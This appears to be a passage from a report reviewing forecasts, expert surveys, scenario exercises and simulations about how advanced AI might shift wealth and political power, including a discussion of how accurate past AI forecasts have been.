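Futurama and AI-Dystopia are good and bad scenarios that assume the same technology, so their relative likelihood matters most here. Metaculus forecasters thought Futurama barely more likely than AI-Dystopia, while Manifold bettors thought it four times as likely. The gap may come partly from the dates, since Metaculus will judge the outcome in 2050 and Manifold's moderators will judge it in 2150. Few people betting today can expect to collect in 2150, so they have little reason to be careful. The balance on Metaculus had hardly changed when the question reached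 245 forecasters, with Futurama at 29.9% and AI-Dystopia at 26.3%.

Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not settle who would hold power. A surveillance state and a country of rival gangs would probably both count as AI-Dystopia, and Singularia combines abundance with complete dependence.

Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) covers only the distribution of power. A singleton is a world with one dominant power rather than several. The 54 forecasters put the chance of a singleton at 50%, with a range from 17% to 74%, so they had little idea which outcome was more likely. The dominant power could be an AI, in which case no small group of humans would be in control.

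In the spring of 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign policy experts how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, meaning the most advanced AI of the day, in 2035. Brandt and Segal describe the survey's 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Respondents answered on a slider that ran from two or three actors to dozens. 46% chose the side nearer two or three, and 54% chose the side nearer dozens.

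Each of those percentages counts everyone on one side of the middle, so a respondent who expected perhaps ten developers could fall in either group. But only about 10% put the slider near the middle, and most expected either very few developers or very many. Brandt and Segal suggest that one group thinks better AI will keep requiring more computing power, while the other expects cheaper methods.

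Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. About 57% of all respondents under 65 expected concentration, so the overall majority for diffusion depends on the oldest group. The sample was also 84% North American, and only a minority rated themselves as familiar with AI's technical side. It would be a mistake to read much into the difference between 46% and 54%.

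Respondents agreed more about governments. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that 75% expect nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state, and only 5% expect domestic institutions to keep up with AI. It also reports that 68% expect the productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a few private actors. These results do not amount to a forecast of the cyberpunk scenario, because a company can gain leverage over a ministry without acquiring its own armed guards. They fit Bremmer's mixture of corporate and state power better.

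The number of developers is also an imperfect guide to who can cut a person off. If three companies competed hard for Ana's business, she might be able to switch when one cut her off. She might have no alternative even with dozens of developers worldwide, if each were the only one allowed to operate in its own country.

### What the narrower questions measure

Other surveys cover parts of the scenarios. The table shows roughly how their questions relate to the three futures.

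| What forecasters estimated | Scenario it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Large democracies that become authoritarian | Concentrated control by a state | Whether the rulers also control access to AI |
| The richest tenth's share of wealth | Concentrated control by owners | Whether a few owners act together, and how everyone else lives |
| Losses from cybercrime | Cyberpunk | Whether the state keeps its monopoly of force |
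| Economic growth and life expectancy | Abundance | Who gets the gains |
| What users would want to be paid to give up AI | Dependence | Whether another provider would do as well |

Forecasts and surveys cover the cyberpunk scenario far less than the other two. None of the surveys in this section included a question about how likely private security companies are to replace the police, or gangs to run whole districts of a rich country. Cybercrime is a poor measure of this kind of disorder, because fraud can grow while the state keeps order.

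### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry and policy researchers through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It puts the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Many of the questions are conditional on a scenario for 2030, such as a "slow" one in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, or a "rapid" one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

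The forecast most relevant to concentrated control comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey from May and June. A well-known democracy index currently classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of these eight will become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay at about two.

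That is a demanding test because the index puts "hybrid regimes" between democracy and authoritarian rule, and Turkey was still in that category in 2024. A government could use AI to weaken its courts and harass journalists a great deal without being counted as authoritarian. But a country could also become authoritarian for reasons unrelated to AI, and its new rulers might still buy their AI from abroad.

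The panel's median expert expects reported cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI progress is rapid. Losses reported to the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 27% a year. At that rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median forecast for that year is $46 billion if AI progress is slow, or growth of 14% a year, and $70 billion if it is rapid, or about 22% a year. In the rapid case, experts see a one-in-four chance that losses will reach $93 billion or more.

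Forecasters were more worried about a single large accident or attack. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's was 35%. Asked when it would happen if it did, experts gave even odds that it would be by 2035. This may matter for who holds power, because more than 60% of the Council on Foreign Relations' respondents thought a serious accident would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. (A similar share thought the release of a leading model as open source would spread it.)

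The same panel gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models, but it suggests that the panel was considering the right kind of event.

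For the abundance scenario, the best figures come from the next survey, in June and July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these median expert forecasts:

| | Recent level | If AI progress is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
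| American life expectancy in 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |

In the rapid case, the median expert also expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. At that rate, an economy doubles in about 14 years. The forecast is still far below the 15% growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Experts gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 10% or more.

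Poorer countries gain less than rich ones in these forecasts. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the median expert expects close to 6% in 2050 if progress is rapid. They would still grow faster than rich countries, but by about one percentage point instead of more than two. At those rates, their combined output would take over 70 years to double relative to that of rich countries, compared with about 30 years at recent rates. Some respondents thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual route out of poverty.

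Life satisfaction barely changes in any of the forecasts. People around the world rated their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average in 2025, and most groups expected 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced. Some respondents doubted that the wealth would reach most people, and others foresaw a crisis of purpose. But the main reason for predicting so little change was that the average hardly ever moves, and the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic barely affected it. A flat forecast is therefore weak evidence about whether most people will live in plenty.

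The panel also estimated how much American chatbot users would, on average, want to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median forecast for 2026 was about $450. A few heavy users can raise this average far above what most users would accept. For example, if nine out of ten users would each take $50 and the tenth would insist on $4,050, the average would be $450.

If AI progress is rapid, the panel expects the figure to reach $1,500 a month by 2030, or about $18,000 a year. A 2019 study using slightly different methods found a similar figure for search engines, $17,530 a year. The panel's question asks about giving up every chatbot at once, so it doesn't measure how much people would mind losing any one of them. The search engine figure has the same limitation, because people who would find it painful to lose search engines altogether could still replace Google with Bing.

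Experts disagree a lot about when any of this might begin. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050. The overall chance of such agreement by 2050 is therefore 40% (50% of 80%), and the chance by 2039 is 20%.

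### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. They used three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked how likely each was. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can work in any home or factory.

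According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, the 69 economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14% and a moderate one 47%. If the rapid scenario occurs, the median economist expects the richest tenth of Americans to hold 75% of the country's wealth in 2030 and 80% in 2050. Their share was last that high in 1939. In that scenario, the median economist also expects the economy to be growing 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in work or looking for it, down from about 62% today. The economists attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

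These are strange numbers to set beside the theories in earlier sections. Drago and Laine, and Trammell and Patel, ask what happens when machines replace nearly all labour. Most of these economists imagine AI that surpasses people at most tasks and still expect more than half of adults to be in the workforce twenty years later. If they are right, strikes and income taxes would keep much of their force, and the main argument that rulers will stop needing the population would not apply before 2050. If they are wrong, it may be because they gave too little weight to a scenario most of them considered unlikely. (Trammell is one of the study's co-authors, so the people who build such models and the people who doubt them do at least talk to each other.)

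The economists were very uncertain, with 80% ranges for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario running from 1% to 7%. The low end would be slower than current growth. Even if the richest tenth held 80% of wealth, that would be far from control by a small group, since a tenth of American households is more than 13 million. Such concentration would make it harder for everyone else to live off capital, but the wealth share doesn't show who could close Ana's account.

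Karger and colleagues found that people's disagreement about AI's economic effects comes more from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy than from different beliefs about how capable AI will get.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2% unless the rapid scenario occurs. Two economists agree that rapid progress would raise growth to 3.5%, but one gives it a 5% chance and the other 25%. Their overall forecasts are about 2.1% and 2.4%, a difference of 0.3 points. Two others agree that the chance is 14%, but one thinks growth would then be 1% and the other 7%. Their forecasts are about 1.9% and 2.7%, a difference of more than 0.8 points. When people disagree this much about the effects of rapid progress, even a large disagreement about how likely it is has less influence on their forecasts.

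Economists have good reasons to disagree about the effects of very capable AI. Some pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, or that power stations take years to build and ageing societies grow slowly. Those who expected the fastest growth thought AI would speed up science enough to overcome these obstacles. Nobody has seen an economy with such AI, and standard models produce different results depending on which tasks still need people. So better benchmarks would not settle the disagreement, though watching what companies do with very capable AI might.

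The abundance scenario also depends on what governments do. Of the six policies in the survey, economists most favoured job retraining, which 71.8% supported, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law. Fewer economists (37.4%) than members of the public (47.9%) supported a universal basic income. The gap was wider for a guaranteed job for everyone, which 13.7% of economists and 57.1% of the public supported. If policy follows public opinion, redistribution may be more generous than economists would recommend.

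### Why conditional forecasts are not overall odds

A conditional forecast is an estimate of what happens if some stated event occurs first. The 25% chance of two more authoritarian countries assumes rapid AI progress. To turn it into an overall chance, one also needs to know how likely rapid progress is, and how likely the same outcome is without it:

overall chance = (chance of rapid progress × 25%) + (chance of no rapid progress × chance of the outcome in that case)

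The economists put the chance of rapid progress at 14%, which makes the first part 3.5%. If the outcome is impossible without rapid progress, the overall chance is also 3.5%, about a seventh of the headline figure. The panel's report gives no figure for the second part, so the table uses two assumed values.

| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Overall chance, if it is 2% without rapid progress | Overall chance, if it is 10% without rapid progress |
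|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5% | 12% |
| 30% | 9% | 15% |
| 50% | 14% | 18% |

None of these figures should be quoted as the experts' view, because the 14% is an average from economists surveyed in the winter, the 25% is a median from AI experts surveyed in the spring, and the two groups read somewhat different descriptions of rapid progress. But the table does show that reporting "a 25% chance that two democracies will fall" leaves out most of the calculation. The overall chance also depends a lot on the case without rapid progress, which gets much less attention.

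Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as claims about cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. A forecaster could correctly predict that the economy will be worse if that party wins, even if its policies do no harm. Similarly, a government that ignores courts and protesters may find it easier to build data centres quickly, so rapid AI progress and lost freedom could occur together partly because they share a cause.

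The panel's experts expect cybercrime losses of $31 billion in 2026 if AI progress is rapid by 2030, and $25 billion if it is slow. AI built in 2030 can't affect losses in 2026, so the forecasters presumably reason that a world heading for the rapid scenario already has better AI. That is reasonable, but it means the $6 billion gap is not an estimate of what a later breakthrough would cost.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

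In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts that ran from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

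| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue | With practical, affordable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (plausibly 12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Inequality and unemployment | More than 10% | 11% |

The 18% chance of catastrophic power concentration within five years is too broadly defined to be read as a prediction of the concentrated control scenario. "Power centralisation" covered both the concentration of power in a few groups and the unfair sharing of AI's benefits. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

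These thresholds are very far apart. A loss of $100 billion is less than Amazon invested in 2025, while the collapse of democracy worldwide would be among the worst events in history. One expert could have given 18% because a monopoly might overcharge its customers by $100 billion, and another because a dictator might take over the world. Saeri and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

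They are also frank about who took part. The experts specialise in AI risks, rated only the risks they knew about, and had no record of accurate forecasting. People who choose to study a danger may well be more worried about it than others. (It would also be wrong to add up the 24 risks, since one disaster could count under several of them.)

The study is more useful for comparing risks. Safeguards reduced the estimate for power centralisation by 7 points, compared with about 10 for reckless competition between developers. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because AI developers are best placed to gain from it. When all the experts chose their top three concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a smaller panel on European policy also put the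 concentration of power in a few companies among its top two emerging issues. Neither ranking is a forecast, because people can reasonably worry most about something they consider fairly unlikely.

### Analysts who use words instead of numbers

Few of the writers who have thought hardest about these scenarios give an overall probability. Most describe likelihood in words, and usually for only one step in the argument.

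Hadshar writes that some of the mechanisms behind extreme power concentration "seem decently likely", such as AI replacing workers and one developer gaining a large lead. Each of those could happen without a small group ending up in charge, so this is not an estimate for the whole scenario. A contributor to an essay collection from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, writing in November 2023, describes a world where people have less and less control over their lives, and thinks a future in which profit comes first is "very likely to produce this kind of world". Karger and colleagues report that the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive economic growth by 2100 at roughly 50%.

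| Analyst | Wording | What it applies to | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | "seem decently likely" | Some causes of power concentration | None stated |
| Essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center | "very likely" | People losing control over their lives | AI services put profit first |
| Scott Alexander | "pretty likely" | Governments acting against extreme inequality | Normal democratic rules still apply |
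| Hammond | "on a knife edge" | Liberal democracy, between surveillance and collapse | None stated |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | "roughly 50% odds", as Karger and colleagues put it | Explosive growth by 2100 | AI can broadly replace human labour |

Forecasts expressed in words are hard to compare. In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. "Decently likely" could cover as wide a range. Hammond's "knife edge" suggests that both bad outcomes are close, but a reader can't tell whether he thinks the chance of avoiding them is 10% or 60%.

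Some of this reluctance is sensible, because a precise number for the structure of society in 2050 can give a false impression of knowledge. But a writer who gives no number can't turn out to be wrong by much.

### Scenario exercises

RAND and the Centre for Future Generations deliberately assign no probabilities to their scenarios. RAND's eight scenarios differ in how centralised AGI development is and which countries gain from it. The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* differ in how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates, and each has two endings.

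Several of the endings resemble the scenarios in this report. In "A bright winter", progress stalls, small open models run on people's own phones and laptops, and AI becomes useful and widely available without making anyone extremely rich. In "Decentralised mayhem", hackers remove the safeguards from a powerful open model and attack shops, logistics companies and local governments. It begins like the cyberpunk scenario, but the response strengthens the state. Europe creates a police force for cyberspace, and America, Europe and China ban the publication of large models. In "Silicon blackmail", a few firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

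The number of scenarios that share an ending doesn't show how likely that ending is, because the Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly for their relevance to policy. Its researchers began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether powerful open-weight models exist, which gives 512 combinations. They dropped those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or unhelpful to policymakers, then grouped the rest. They left out the combination in which powerful open models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more for policy. Ana's abundance story, with a harmless open-weight model in the basement, comes close to that combination.

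Scenarios like these are useful for testing plans. A city could ask whether its water supply would survive "Decentralised mayhem", regardless of how likely that scenario is. Scenarios also help people notice which assumptions have failed. In both endings of the stalled scenario, progress had levelled off by late 2026 for lack of data and money, but that has not happened.

The journalist Paul Mason instead tried to calculate an answer. In *Will AI kill capitalism?*, Mason (2026) describes a war game about Britain between now and 2060, with five players: the state, established British companies, workers, the American AI giants and China. Each player remembers what the others did and can cooperate, resist or try something drastic, such as a mass strike or a ban on corporate ownership of AI. Mason ran the game tens of thousands of times as a Monte Carlo simulation, varying the random choices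 to see how often each outcome occurred.

Mason could not make the simulation produce a stable capitalism by 2060, whatever starting values he used. In nearly all the runs where the state stayed democratic, it sided with British business and workers against the American companies, and accepted worse AI for the sake of independence. In many runs, Britain moved beyond capitalism.

The 50,000 runs make this sound more certain than it is. Repeating a simulation shows what its rules imply, but doesn't test whether the rules are right. In a much simpler game with six elections, each with a 5% chance of a crisis that ends capitalism for good, capitalism survives in 74% of runs. If the chance is 30%, it survives in 12%, and at 50% in fewer than 2%. More runs would make these percentages more precise, but wouldn't show which chance is realistic.

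One of Mason's rules seems especially important. If support for democratic, centrist government falls below 40%, the state has to ally with one group of companies against the other. Real governments have survived with less support than that. Mason also predicted a move beyond capitalism in 2015, before modern chatbots existed, so it isn't surprising that the game he designed led to the same conclusion. The game is still useful because it includes conflict over who gets the gains, which the economic models leave out, and gives a plausible reason for a democracy to resist foreign control of its AI. But "no stable capitalism" could describe any of the three scenarios, or none of them.

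### How good have AI forecasts been?

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
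|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024) | Around 2054 | September 2026 |

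Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel on the two tests, so the typical forecast missed by even more than his. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of the last kind by the end of 2027. Superforecasters did no better, even much closer to the event. Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026 they gave it a 5% chance of happening that year.

Some forecasts for the year ahead have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that a different group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The two largest errors were underestimates, of about 13 points on a test of computer use and 20 points on a test of hacking.

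The wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as the expertise of the people answering it. Korzekwa and other researchers reported that 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to believe, and anyone who quotes only one of the dates leaves out how much the forecast depends on the question.

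The most natural correction to the estimates of who will hold power is to give rapid progress more than a 14% chance, since economists made that estimate before most of the surprises of 2026. How much more is unclear, because Todd's clearest misses were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, while the rapid scenario also requires robots that can work in any factory and AI that can run a business.

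The record is no reason to raise the conditional forecasts in the same way, because people who were wrong about mathematics could be right about politics, or wrong in the opposite direction. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters did not expect large effects on growth or employment by now, and so far there have been none. This is only slight evidence in favour of the economists who think even very capable AI will change the economy slowly, because AI in 2026 still falls well short of the rapid scenario they were asked to imagine.

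Most of the forecasts relevant to power can't be checked for a long time. The one about democracies is for 2040, and those about wealth and growth are for 2050. The cybercrime forecast can be checked first. The FBI will probably publish its figures for 2026 next spring, and they can be compared with the panel's forecasts of $25 billion in the slow scenario and $31 billion in the rapid one.
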